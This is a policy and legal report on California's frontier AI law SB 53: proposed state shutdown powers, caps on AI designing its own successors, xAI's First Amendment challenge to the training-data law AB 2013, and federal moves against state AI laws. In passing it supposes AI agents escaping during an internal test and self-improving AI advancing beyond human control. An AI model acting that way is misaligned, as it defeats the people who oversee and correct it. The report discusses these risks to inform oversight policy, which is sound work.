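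California could follow that approach by defining an emergency narrowly, requiring written evidence, and giving the developer a hearing within days. It could also limit an order to the dangerous use of a model. If agents escaped during an internal test, for example, the state could stop the test without cutting off the company's customers.

Bullock had expected the "kill switch" proposal to be of little use but was "pleasantly surprised" by the advice on how emergency powers should work. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation might not persuade a large company to turn off its most valuable product, so officials would probably also need a quick way to get a court order to enforce a shutdown.

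### Limits on AI that builds AI

The most novel proposal concerns recursive self-improvement, which Newsom's office defines as an AI model designing its own successor without human input. If each model builds a more capable one, AI could advance faster than people can understand or control it. Eight days before GovOps published its report, Ziosi and her co-authors urged California to prepare for fully automated AI research.

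The internal-use summaries that SB 53 requires don't have to show how much of a company's research its models are doing. GovOps would have developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. For instance, if that amount rose from 5 to 40 percent of a company's research computing in a year, officials could ask what the models were doing and who was supervising them.

The figure would need a careful definition. A company uses AI to develop AI when an engineer asks a model to fix one line of code, and also when a team of AI agents designs and runs experiments all night. If each company decided which of these to count, officials could not compare the results. Evaluators could check the figures against a company's computing records. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of frontier AI, wanted verification organizations to monitor steps toward self-improvement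 as their first priority.

Bullock summarized the recommendation as a ban on recursive self-improvement, while Newsom's office describes it as authority to cap the practice. If the state only had the power to impose caps, such research could continue until the state set a limit, which might be a maximum amount of computing power or a requirement that people approve each major step. "Without human input" would be a poor legal test on its own, because a company could avoid it by having an employee sign off on the models' decisions.

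A cap that applied only in California might also lead developers to move the research to another state or country. The state could reduce that risk by covering any developer that offers its models to Californians, but laboratories outside California would be harder for it to inspect.

### Cost, innovation and the state's competence

GovOps wants baseline standards for "all" AI developers, a much larger group than SB 53 covers. A small company could struggle to pay for the tests and record-keeping that a large one can afford. Darren Kimura of AI Squared raised the same concern about OpenAI's August proposals. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by applying simple standards to all developers and reserving embedded evaluators for the most capable models.

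Revenue is a poor guide to which developers need the strictest oversight. Under SB 53, a company that spends $2 billion a year on research but earns $50 million doesn't count as a large developer. According to AVERI, GovOps recommended that heavy spending on AI research and development be enough to subject a company to the stricter duties. This would cover well-funded laboratories with few products while leaving out most startups.

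Feasibility also depends on the supply of evaluators, since a mandate could give a few qualified organizations more work than they could do. In October, lawmakers were still learning about evaluators' work and its pitfalls, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Publishing the state's criteria by May 2027 should help new organizations prepare, but they will still need to train their staff.

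Critics can also question whether California has the expertise to write the standards or decide when to use a shutdown power. In 2025, OpenAI raised similar doubts about state testing. Licensed evaluators could supply much of the technical knowledge the state lacks, and California could borrow from existing standards. State officials would still have to judge conflicting advice, perhaps within hours.

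Reich defended the plan by saying that there was more oversight of the cafeteria at a frontier AI company than of its models, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The comparison supports having some oversight, but it doesn't answer the objection about competence, because health inspectors apply well-established tests and AI evaluators are still developing theirs.

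### Reactions from companies and the next governor

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a leader of the working group behind SB 53 and now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, said the company was encouraged that the report advanced discussion of issues such as independent evaluation.

OpenAI's August proposals for SB 53 overlapped with only part of the plan, since they did not include outside verification or a state power to shut down models. The company also favored mandatory national rules. Newsom presented his plan in Washington and asked Congress and President Trump to adopt it or treat it as "a floor, not a ceiling," so a national law would not necessarily end California's requirements.

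The Business Software Alliance, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had objected to weaker measures. They would have more to oppose in a bill with compulsory audits, though support from individual developers could weaken their case.

Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, called the report a detailed roadmap and urged quick action. He also expected disagreements over cost, timing, and the powers of the states and the federal government. Fathom could benefit from a mandate because it had expected to qualify as a certifier.

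Governor-elect Xavier Becerra's support matters most because he will decide whether to sign most of the resulting bills. In September, neither he nor his Republican opponent, Steve Hilton, would commit to firm AI safety policies, according to CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026). After winning, Becerra called the report "a starting point that I will build on" and said AI companies should not "grade their own safety".

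He promised to work quickly with the legislature on standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and "real shutdown authority". His list did not include a cap on self-improving AI. He said he would make further adjustments if the evidence supported them, so he could still adopt a cap later or drop the idea.

### What the legislature must do

The new legislature convenes on 7 December 2026, and members can introduce bills from that day. Newsom said on 1 December that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the report. He did not name them, but Wolffe (2026), in *With Becerra in the wings*, identified two relevant proposals:

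- Senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill on the pace of AI development. He announced it in October, before GovOps published its report.
- Senator Jerry McNerney has proposed state safety standards and mandatory evaluations. His bill would add the compulsion that his own SB 813 lacks.

At a committee hearing in October, before the report appeared, lawmakers questioned AI company executives and experts and called for a "comprehensive" set of safeguards (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*).

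A bill needs a majority in each house and the governor's signature. If it passes in the 2027 regular session, it will normally take effect on 1 January 2028. Lawmakers can make it effective immediately by passing it as an urgency measure, but that takes a two-thirds vote in each house. SB 53 passed with more than two-thirds in both, though it required much less of developers.

Newsom said a special session would be ideal, and AVERI urged him to call one. Only a governor can do so, and the decision will more likely fall to Becerra, who takes office on 4 January. Under California's constitution, only urgency measures and a few other kinds of law can take effect immediately, although Wolffe wrote that laws from a special session could do so. An ordinary law passed in a special session takes effect on the 91st day after the session ends, which could still be months earlier than under the regular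 schedule.

Newsom also planned to issue another executive order in the week of 7 December, so that agencies could "hit the ground running" if the bills pass. He denied trying to influence the next administration. Agencies could start hiring and planning under such an order, and GovOps could already write strict criteria for verification organizations under SB 813. Neither step would require developers to accept an evaluator, report more incidents or obey a shutdown order. Becerra could also withdraw Newsom's orders once in office.

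## xAI's lawsuit against California's training-data disclosure law

On 29 December 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Attorney General Rob Bonta in a federal court in California over AB 2013, a state law that makes developers publish information about the data they use to train AI systems. The suit raised much the same question as the December 2025 order, which eighteen days earlier had directed federal officials to look for state laws that compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment. xAI did not challenge SB 53, but its case is the nearest test so far of how courts may treat that law's disclosure duties.

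### What developers must publish

Newsom signed AB 2013 in September 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its author, Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, said consumers could use the information to compare competing AI systems, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. The developer of a generative AI system that Californians can use must post a "high-level summary" of the datasets behind it on its website. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces the twelve topics that a summary must address. They include:

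- the sources or owners of the datasets, and how the data serve the system's purpose;
- the number of data points, which can be a general range, and their types;
- whether the data include copyrighted material or personal information;
- whether the developer bought or licensed the data, and whether it cleaned or modified them;
- when the developer collected the data and first used them;
- whether the developer uses synthetic data, which it generates instead of collecting.

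An illustrator who wants to know whether xAI trained its Grok models on one of her drawings might learn where a dataset came from and when xAI collected it. But the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

AB 2013 has no threshold for computing power or revenue, and it covers systems released since the start of 2022. It exempts systems used only for security, used only for operating aircraft, or developed for federal national security purposes. It has no exception for trade secrets, as LawAI noted.

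xAI posted a limited disclosure as a precaution. In a footnote to xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company identified that disclosure as its Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework of 30 December 2025, the kind of document that SB 53 requires from large developers. It feared that California would find the disclosure insufficient under AB 2013.

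### xAI's claims and California's answers

xAI filed its motion on 16 January 2026. It asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped California from enforcing AB 2013 against the company while the case continued.

**Taking of property.** The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property. xAI argued that the sources and sizes of its datasets, and its methods of cleaning them, are trade secrets because competitors would value them and the company works to keep them confidential. It argued that publishing them would destroy its right to exclude others, and that California offers no compensation.

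As a fallback, xAI relied on a test that weighs the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. The company began developing models in early 2023, before lawmakers introduced AB 2013, and said it had expected its secrets to remain legally protected.

In *Monsanto*, the company had submitted pesticide data to the federal government. The Court found a possible taking only for data submitted while a statute guaranteed confidentiality, and none for data submitted after Congress had changed the rules. By that reasoning, xAI's claim is weaker for Grok-3 and Grok-4, which it released after Newsom signed AB 2013, than for its first two models. xAI could answer that Monsanto got permission to sell its pesticides in exchange for the data, whereas California gives AI developers nothing comparable.

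xAI argued that AB 2013 compels speech by forcing the company to convey particular content, and that it discriminates by viewpoint. As evidence of discrimination, xAI cited the law's exemptions and a legislative analysis that described the law as a way to identify bias in AI systems. It also said that consumers care how well a model performs, while detailed information about datasets mainly helps competitors.

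California replied that the law requires developers to disclose facts that help people choose between AI products. Bonta called this "classic commercial speech" in his appeal brief, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026).

xAI argued that AB 2013 is unconstitutionally vague. A law violates due process if it does not give people fair notice of what it requires. xAI objected that AB 2013 does not define "dataset" or "data point", and said it could not tell whether a summary should run to 100 words or 100 pages.

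### The First Amendment tests

The compelled speech claim is the most important for SB 53, and the outcome may depend on how strictly the court reviews the law. Three tests are in dispute:

| Test | When courts generally use it | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The law compels or restricts speech because of its content | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |
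| Intermediate scrutiny (*Central Hudson*) | The law regulates commercial speech and the *Zauderer* test does not apply | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | The law compels factual, uncontroversial commercial disclosures | The law is reasonably related to a substantial interest and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome |

*Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) concerned an Ohio lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost. He did not mention that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to say so, reasoning that a business has little constitutional interest in withholding facts about its own services.

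The Court limited this test in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy centers, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice described the state's services instead of the centers' own, and because abortion was plainly controversial. It also rejected a separate notice for unlicensed centers because California had shown only a hypothetical problem and the notice was too burdensome. But the Court said it was not questioning familiar health and safety warnings or factual, uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products.

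xAI cited *NIFLA* as a strict scrutiny case. The Court actually found that the notice for licensed centers would fail even intermediate scrutiny, so it did not have to decide whether the strictest test applied.

The precedent most helpful to xAI is *X Corp. v. Bonta*, which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, decided in 2024. The case concerned AB 587, a California law that required social media companies to report to the Attorney General how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court applied strict scrutiny and found those requirements probably unconstitutional because companies would have had to describe their practices in the state's terms, and so take a position on what counts as hate speech or disinformation.

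The court accepted that a company's existing content policies might be commercial speech. But it treated a company's opinions about those policies, and its reasons for them, as a different kind of speech, as Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) explained in a brief supporting California.

A year later, in *PhRMA v. Stolfi*, the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law that requires drug manufacturers to report information about certain drugs to a state agency. The agency usually publishes the reports but withholds trade secrets unless the public interest requires their release (Ninth Circuit, 2025). *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, an article in the legal newsletter Part of the Appeal, interpreted the decision to mean that duties to report to the government face strict scrutiny only if they require a political or ideological statement.

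### The ruling on the injunction

On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013. He found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win on any of its claims.

Law360's *X.AI LLC v. Rob Bonta* (2026) reports that xAI had not shown, for its takings claim, that AB 2013 would implicate trade secrets. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that Bernal criticized the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the AI industry. xAI could still try to prove the claim with more specific evidence, which courts can keep confidential.

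Bernal treated the disclosures as commercial speech because they help people decide whether to use xAI's models. For example, a user might want to know whether a model was trained on certain medical data before relying on its answers. Bernal found nothing in the law's text suggesting that California was trying to influence what the models say.

The judge then applied intermediate scrutiny. He suggested that AB 2013 might satisfy *Zauderer*, but noted that the Supreme Court had rarely used that test outside misleading advertising. Under intermediate scrutiny, he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. Further evidence might show that the summaries are of little use to consumers, or that California could achieve its goal with a narrower law. California won at this stage mainly because xAI had the burden of proof and the record contained little evidence.

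On vagueness, Bernal thought the list of twelve topics made "high-level summary" clear enough for now. He also noted that xAI used the word "dataset" without difficulty throughout its complaint.

### The appeal and the federal government

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit and called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom" in its opening brief, according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. It argued that commercial speech covers only speech that proposes a transaction, and that it had no economic reason to publish the information. It also tried to distinguish the Oregon case, where companies reported to the government instead of publishing the information themselves.

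Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology answered that food and tobacco companies have no economic reason to publish unwelcome facts about their products either, yet courts treat many such disclosures as commercial speech. The group compared AB 2013 to an ingredient label and noted that xAI had itself compared training data to ingredients in its trade-secret argument. It also wants the Ninth Circuit to apply *Zauderer*, as that court did in a 2019 case about cell phone safety disclosures. The Knight Institute, which defends free speech, also supported a relaxed test in its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026).

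The Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision by 28 November, Popular AI reported. AB 2013 remains in force. The court could uphold Bernal's ruling on the narrow ground that xAI lacked evidence, which would have little bearing on SB 53. A broad ruling for xAI under strict scrutiny could endanger disclosure duties in SB 53 and in the New York and Illinois laws, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. Even a ruling that applies intermediate scrutiny would give companies a firmer basis for lawsuits than one that applies *Zauderer*.

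Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports California in the case, told Transformer that xAI's chance of winning was "probably pretty low" but that the consequences could be very large. Bernal's remark about a distinct possibility suggests somewhat more risk.

xAI, which has also sued Colorado over its AI law, brought the suit on its own, and the federal government is not a party. But the administration has a chance to influence the law that governs the case. On 22 June the Supreme Court asked for the government's views on whether to hear the drug industry's challenge to the Oregon law, now called *PhRMA v. O'Day*. The Court makes such requests in only about a dozen cases a term, according to *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech* (Morgan, 2026). xAI had filed a brief supporting the drug industry in March, according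 to the docket (U.S. Supreme Court, *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, Petitioner v. Sean O'Day*, 2026).

If the Supreme Court took the Oregon case and reversed it, California would lose a precedent that helps it defend both AB 2013 and SB 53. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology argued that older Ninth Circuit decisions would still support AB 2013.

### Which SB 53 duties are most exposed

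The basic transparency report is the least vulnerable to legal challenge of SB 53's public disclosures. A model's release date, languages and intended uses are facts about a product, and they are less commercially sensitive than the origin of its training data. If AB 2013 survives xAI's lawsuit, the requirement to publish this report almost certainly will too.

Reports of critical safety incidents also look fairly safe. Companies submit them confidentially to Cal OES rather than to the public, and the reports mostly state facts, such as that someone stole a model's weights and a person died as a result, not political views. But confidentiality is not a complete defense. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that required charities to name their major donors to the Attorney General in confidence, because the rule burdened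 freedom of association.

The confidential summaries of risk from internal use are somewhat more vulnerable to challenge because they require judgments about danger. The commercial speech cases also apply less clearly to them, since they can concern models that no customer will ever use. California would have to justify them by its interest in public safety rather than in helping buyers choose. But if the Ninth Circuit accepted xAI's distinction between reporting to the government and publishing to everyone, the summaries would be easier to defend.

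The framework is the most open to challenge because it is public and requires the most judgment. A large developer must explain how it sets thresholds for "catastrophic risk", as the state defines it, and how it limits that risk. Some people in the industry and the federal government doubt that AI poses such a risk. A developer that shared their doubts could argue, as X Corp. did about hate speech, that California was making it discuss a contested subject in the state's terms. The published summaries of risk assessments are open to a similar objection, though test results are easier to defend as factual.

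A Ninth Circuit ruling on two California climate laws gives this argument some support. In November 2025 the court temporarily blocked a law that requires companies to publish reports on their climate-related financial risks, but not a companion law on greenhouse gas emissions. The law firm FBT Gibbons inferred in *Ninth Circuit Pauses SB 261 Climate Risk Reporting* that the court saw more serious First Amendment problems in narrative reports than in measured quantities. SB 53's frameworks are also narratives about risk, but the court's temporary order did not decide whether the blocked law was constitutional.

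California would have good answers. A framework describes how a company handles dangers from its own product, so it is closer to a safety disclosure than to an opinion on political speech. The company chooses the thresholds and safeguards, and can write that it considers the risk small. Leading developers also published frameworks before SB 53 required them, so it is harder to argue that the requirement is a heavy burden.

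The clause that makes companies justify material changes to their frameworks is harder to defend on these grounds. In *X Corp.*, the Ninth Circuit distinguished a company's policies from its reasons for them, and this clause requires reasons. A court could strike down that clause and leave the rest of the framework duty in place.

If a court applied strict scrutiny to the whole framework, California could probably show a compelling interest in preventing mass deaths, but it would have more trouble showing that publication was necessary. A challenger could point to SB 53's confidential reports as a less restrictive way to inform the state. California could reply that confidential reports would not let outsiders compare a company's promises with its conduct, as the Midas Project did in its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex.

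If a court struck down the framework duty, SB 53 would also lose most of its control over developers' conduct, though the severability clause could save the rest of the law.

### Trade secrets and redaction

The takings claim would be much weaker against SB 53. xAI complained that AB 2013 gave it no way to designate information as confidential, but SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish and keeps their reports to the state confidential.

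Redaction also helps California on the First Amendment claim, since a duty that leaves out trade secrets is less burdensome and more narrowly tailored.

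## Federal action against state AI laws since the order

The federal government is not a party to xAI's California case, but in 2026 the Justice Department backed the company's lawsuits against Colorado and Minnesota. As of early December, the federal government was not known to have sued over SB 53 or any other California AI law.

### The AI Litigation Task Force

The Attorney General created the task force on 9 January 2026, a day before the order's deadline. The founding memo, the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), repeats the order's mandate almost word for word and names no state law. The Attorney General or a designee leads the task force. Its members come from several offices, including the Civil Division and the Solicitor General's office, which represents the government in the Supreme Court. They must consult four White House advisers about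 state laws "that warrant challenge", so the White House has a say in which laws the task force contests.

The department has said little about which laws it has in mind. When S&P Global Market Intelligence asked about the task force in early 2026, the department pointed to the memo and declined to comment further.

### Colorado's AI Act

The first known case concerned Colorado's AI Act, SB 24-205, the only state law that the December 2025 order named. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024. It covered "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a mortgage, a university place or a job. It included some disclosure and reporting duties, but its central provision required developers of these systems, and businesses that used them, to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, including unlawful differences in outcome that nobody intended.

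xAI sued on 9 April 2026. According to Fox News, the company argued that the Act would force developers' models to produce "progressive ideology", which would violate the First Amendment.

On 24 April the Justice Department moved to join the case with a different argument, that the Act violated the Equal Protection Clause, which limits a state's power to treat people differently by race or sex (Justice Department, 2026). If a bank's software approved a smaller share of applicants from one racial group, even without considering race, the Act might have required the developer and the bank to reduce the gap. The department argued that the Act would in effect compel companies to discriminate. It also objected to an exemption for systems designed to increase diversity or "redress historic discrimination".

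The argument about unintended disparities matters well beyond AI, because federal employment law has treated some such disparities as illegal for decades. Colorado could also have answered that the Act required reasonable care, not equal results. But the department had some support from *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), where the Supreme Court ruled against a city that discarded a promotion exam because of the racial pattern in its results. The Court decided that case under the employment statute and left the constitutional question open. No court ruled on the department's argument in Colorado, because the state soon replaced the Act.

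It is unclear whether this counts as the task force's first case. LexBlog credits the task force with the filing, but the department's announcement does not mention the task force. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026) also note this omission in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The announcement quotes the heads of the Civil Division and the Civil Rights Division. Of these two divisions, the January memo lists only the Civil Division as part of the task force, though it lets the Attorney General add others.

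Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, agreed to suspend enforcement of the original Act, rather than defend it in court, while lawmakers rewrote it. A federal magistrate judge approved the suspension on 27 April, and Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May.

The new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about consumers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) describes its main requirements as transparency, documentation and rights for affected consumers. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that the law no longer includes a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, thought the changes might leave the court with nothing to decide on some or all of the claims.

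The lawsuit is nevertheless still delaying enforcement. Colorado's new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, and Weiser's office scheduled a hearing on its rules for 26 October 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). Once the rules are final, xAI has 28 days to ask the court for an injunction. LawFuel reported that the suspension lasts until 14 days after the court rules on that request. If Weiser finished the rules on 1 February, for example, xAI could file as late as 1 March. Other companies may have less protection, since Cooper and colleagues described the original agreement as a promise not to enforce the Act against xAI.

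The lawsuit probably made Colorado's rewrite of the Act more urgent, but federal pressure does not fully explain the state's retreat. Governor Polis invited lawmakers to revise the Act when he signed it in 2024, and they postponed it at a special session in August 2025, months before the order. He also supported the proposed ten-year federal moratorium on state AI laws, which Attorney General Weiser opposed. In California, by contrast, both the governor and the attorney general opposed the order.

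The Justice Department could not easily reuse its Colorado argument to challenge SB 53, because SB 53 does not regulate discrimination or treat groups of people differently. xAI's First Amendment argument is closer to the compelled speech claim a developer might bring against SB 53's requirement to publish a safety framework.

### The Minnesota case

The department's other known filing concerned a Minnesota ban on AI "nudification" tools, which alter a picture of a person to realistically show intimate parts not visible in the original. The penalty is $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the ban took effect, arguing that the ban restricted too much lawful speech. By 20 August the Justice Department had filed in support of the company (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*).

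The court refused to block the ban, first on 31 July and again on 4 September. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* gives two main reasons for the second decision. xAI had waited about three months after the law passed to sue, and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. xAI appealed the same day.

Delay could also weaken a company's request for emergency relief from SB 53. A developer that has complied since January 2026 would have trouble explaining why it could no longer wait for a trial. Both the developer and the federal government could still challenge the law in an ordinary lawsuit.

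The Minnesota filing also casts doubt on the White House's assurance that it would not target state laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story published in June, reported that assurance and found no indication that the White House had gone to court over a state AI law or withheld money because of one. The story missed the Justice Department's Colorado court filing from seven weeks earlier.

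### The Commerce Department's overdue list

The Commerce Department's evaluation of "onerous" state AI laws was due on 11 March 2026. It could have shown whether the administration considered SB 53 a target, since the department had to look for unconstitutional disclosure requirements. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, reported in June that the department had published neither the evaluation nor the notice restricting broadband funds for states with onerous laws. No reliable report of either document had appeared by early December.

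On 19 February two House Republicans, Gabe Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York, had asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to include Colorado's AI Act and New York's RAISE Act on the list, S&P Global Market Intelligence reported. They argued in their letter, which Evans's office released, that general laws already protected consumers from many of AI's risks.

Their request about New York also matters for California because New York's RAISE Act now closely matches SB 53. If the Commerce Department objected to the RAISE Act's disclosure requirements, it would have little reason to leave SB 53 off the list.

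The lack of a Commerce Department list of state laws gives SB 53 only limited protection. The law firm Baker Botts expected Commerce to identify laws before the task force challenged them. But the order does not require the Justice Department to wait, and the Justice Department joined the Colorado case without a list.

The delay had a larger effect on the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), whose proceeding on a federal disclosure standard would come closest to SB 53's subject. The FCC must open that proceeding within 90 days after the Commerce Department publishes its list. The deadline would have been 9 June if the list had been published on time, but the 90 days have not begun because there is still no list.

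The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) missed its March deadline too, but it published a proposed policy statement in July and took comments until the end of the month. In the announcement, the FTC (2026) argued that AI companies may deceive consumers by distorting their systems' answers for undisclosed ideological purposes. It also argued that federal law implicitly preempts state laws requiring such distortion, to the extent that they conflict with federal law. Its example was Colorado's AI Act, which the state had repealed in May. The announcement does not mention SB 53, and the argument does not fit that law because it does not regulate models' answers.

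The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, urged the FTC to withdraw the proposal (EFF, 2026). It argued that the proposal would make the FTC judge which AI answers were accurate enough, and that the FTC could not preempt state laws that Congress had not displaced. A policy statement mainly describes how an agency interprets the law, so California could still ask a court to reject the FTC's interpretation.

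### How other states responded

The order could discourage state legislation even if the administration seldom sued, but the evidence for this effect is mixed. The law firm Cooley (2026) observed in April that some states were reconsidering or delaying their AI laws. In June, however, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that state lawmakers had introduced more AI bills than in 2025, and that Republicans were among the sponsors.

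Many of the new bills were narrower than earlier ones. The Associated Press attributed this to governors who had vetoed or otherwise derailed broad measures they considered too burdensome. Some states also chose disclosure rules. Since 1 October, for example, Connecticut has required employers to state in official layoff notices whether the job losses involved AI, according to Mills.

Illinois lawmakers passed their frontier AI bill almost unanimously, despite the threat of federal action. Its sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, told the Associated Press that the state is "pretty independent."

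### Proposals in Congress

An act of Congress would be the surest way to displace SB 53, but Congress had not passed one by early December 2026. The White House's legislative framework of 20 March combined preemption with requests for federal laws on children's safety, intellectual property and free speech, according to the Associated Press. Those subjects do not include catastrophic risk, and neither do the order's exemptions. A law that followed this outline would probably stop California from enforcing SB 53 and create no similar federal disclosure requirements.

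The June Obernolte–Trahan draft offered more in return for its three-year ban on state laws, because it would also impose federal duties to address and disclose catastrophic risks, the central subject of SB 53. Law360 reported that the ban would cover laws "targeting the development of AI models".

Much of SB 53 fits that description. A framework covers how a company tests and secures models before release, and the confidential summaries concern models the company may never release. California could argue that the three-year ban does not reach transparency reports, which are due when a developer releases a model, or whistleblower protections, which are part of the state's labor law. Developers would answer that every section applies to them because they develop frontier models.

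The ban would have suspended SB 53, not repealed it. If the draft had become law on 1 March 2027, for example, California could have resumed enforcement on 1 March 2030, unless Congress had extended the ban. During the ban, the state might still have used older laws, such as the consumer protection and nuisance laws in its lawsuit against OpenAI, because those laws do not target AI. It could not have required testing during model training, as state officials proposed in November.

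The federal duties might not adequately replace SB 53 even if they address the same subject. A federal law could require companies to publish their approach to catastrophic risk but omit incident reports, whistleblower protections or fines. It could also cover a different group of developers. California could not fill those gaps during the three-year ban.

The two other federal bills that California's attorney general opposed in 2026, the KIDS Act and the SECURE Data Act, would have had much less effect on SB 53.

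| Proposal | Likely effect on SB 53 | Similar federal disclosure duties |
|---|---|---|
| White House framework, March | California could probably no longer enforce it | Not among the laws requested |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June | Three-year ban on enforcing much or all of it | Yes, on catastrophic risk |
| KIDS Act | Little or none, since the bill covers online dangers to children | No |
| SECURE Data Act | Little or none, since the bill covers privacy | No |

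The Obernolte–Trahan draft quickly drew what the Associated Press called "withering criticism" from important Democrats and Republicans. Opposition within the president's party makes preemption harder to pass, as the Senate's 2025 vote against the moratorium showed. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapses, and supporters must reintroduce it.

### The White House Accord

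The administration also sought commitments directly from AI companies. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.

On 3 December, the White House announced deadlines under the accord, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

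These commitments overlap with what SB 53 requires companies' frameworks to cover on internal governance and outside assessors. The accord goes further on assessors, since SB 53 does not require companies to hire any. If the companies keep to the schedule, they will have auditors a year before Illinois's audit requirement begins.

SB 53 goes further than the December accord with the White House in making companies' commitments public and enforceable. The accord does not replace the law's rules on publication, incident reports and whistleblowers, and it sets no penalty for a company that breaks its voluntary commitments.

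A large developer could make its promise to the White House enforceable in California by writing it into the framework that SB 53 requires the developer to follow.

The accord does not preempt SB 53, because a voluntary commitment is neither a federal statute nor a regulation. Even if a court treated the accord as a contract, SB 53's exception for federal contracts would not exempt companies from much, because a company can hire an auditor under the accord and still publish the framework California requires. If the federal government issued the standards due in January as guidance, Cal OES could accept them in place of California's incident reporting rules, but only if they were at least as strict about incidents.

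## Whether disclosure made SB 53 a harder federal target

As of early December 2026, the Justice Department had backed lawsuits against prescriptive AI laws in Colorado and Minnesota but had not challenged SB 53. Disclosure might have protected SB 53 by making it harder to defeat in court, less attractive to attack politically, or less worth preempting in Congress.

### Conflict with existing federal law

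The December 2025 order tells the Justice Department's task force to challenge state laws that existing federal regulations preempt. Almost no federal regulation deals with the safety of frontier models, so Bullock expected "slim pickings" for the task force. He added that if a costly state law plausibly conflicted with federal rules, the affected companies could already have sued without the department's help.

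The same gap protects prescriptive state laws. Congress has not told developers how to test a frontier model or when to shut one down, so a state rule on either subject has little federal law to contradict.

A new federal regulation could change this, and disclosure laws would probably be the first affected. The order directs the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a disclosure standard, but it doesn't direct any agency to consider one for testing or shutdown. Bullock, like the state attorneys general, doubted that the FCC has authority over AI. He cited Lawrence Spiwak, who called the attempt "a Quixotic exercise in futility" even though he supports preemption.

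Prescriptive laws face a separate problem when the federal government uses the product, because the Constitution does not let a state directly regulate federal operations. If California ordered a developer to shut down a model that the military was using, the Justice Department could sue to protect the government's work. SB 53 largely avoids this problem because it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

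### The dormant Commerce Clause

The order also directs the task force to challenge state laws that unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. The Supreme Court has long read this as an implied limit on the states, called the dormant Commerce Clause, that applies even when Congress has passed no law on a subject.

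The appellate lawyer Paul Mezzina divided the doctrine into three rules in a16z's *The Dormant Commerce Clause, Explained*, a panel discussion hosted by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which opposes many state AI laws:

- **Discrimination.** A state may not favor its own businesses over those of other states. New Jersey, for example, could not close its landfills to garbage from elsewhere.
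- **Control of other states.** A state may regulate only what happens within its borders or has a sufficient connection to it.
- **Excessive burden.** A court can strike down a law that treats everyone alike if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. This is the *Pike* test, named after a 1970 case about where a company had to pack Arizona cantaloupes.

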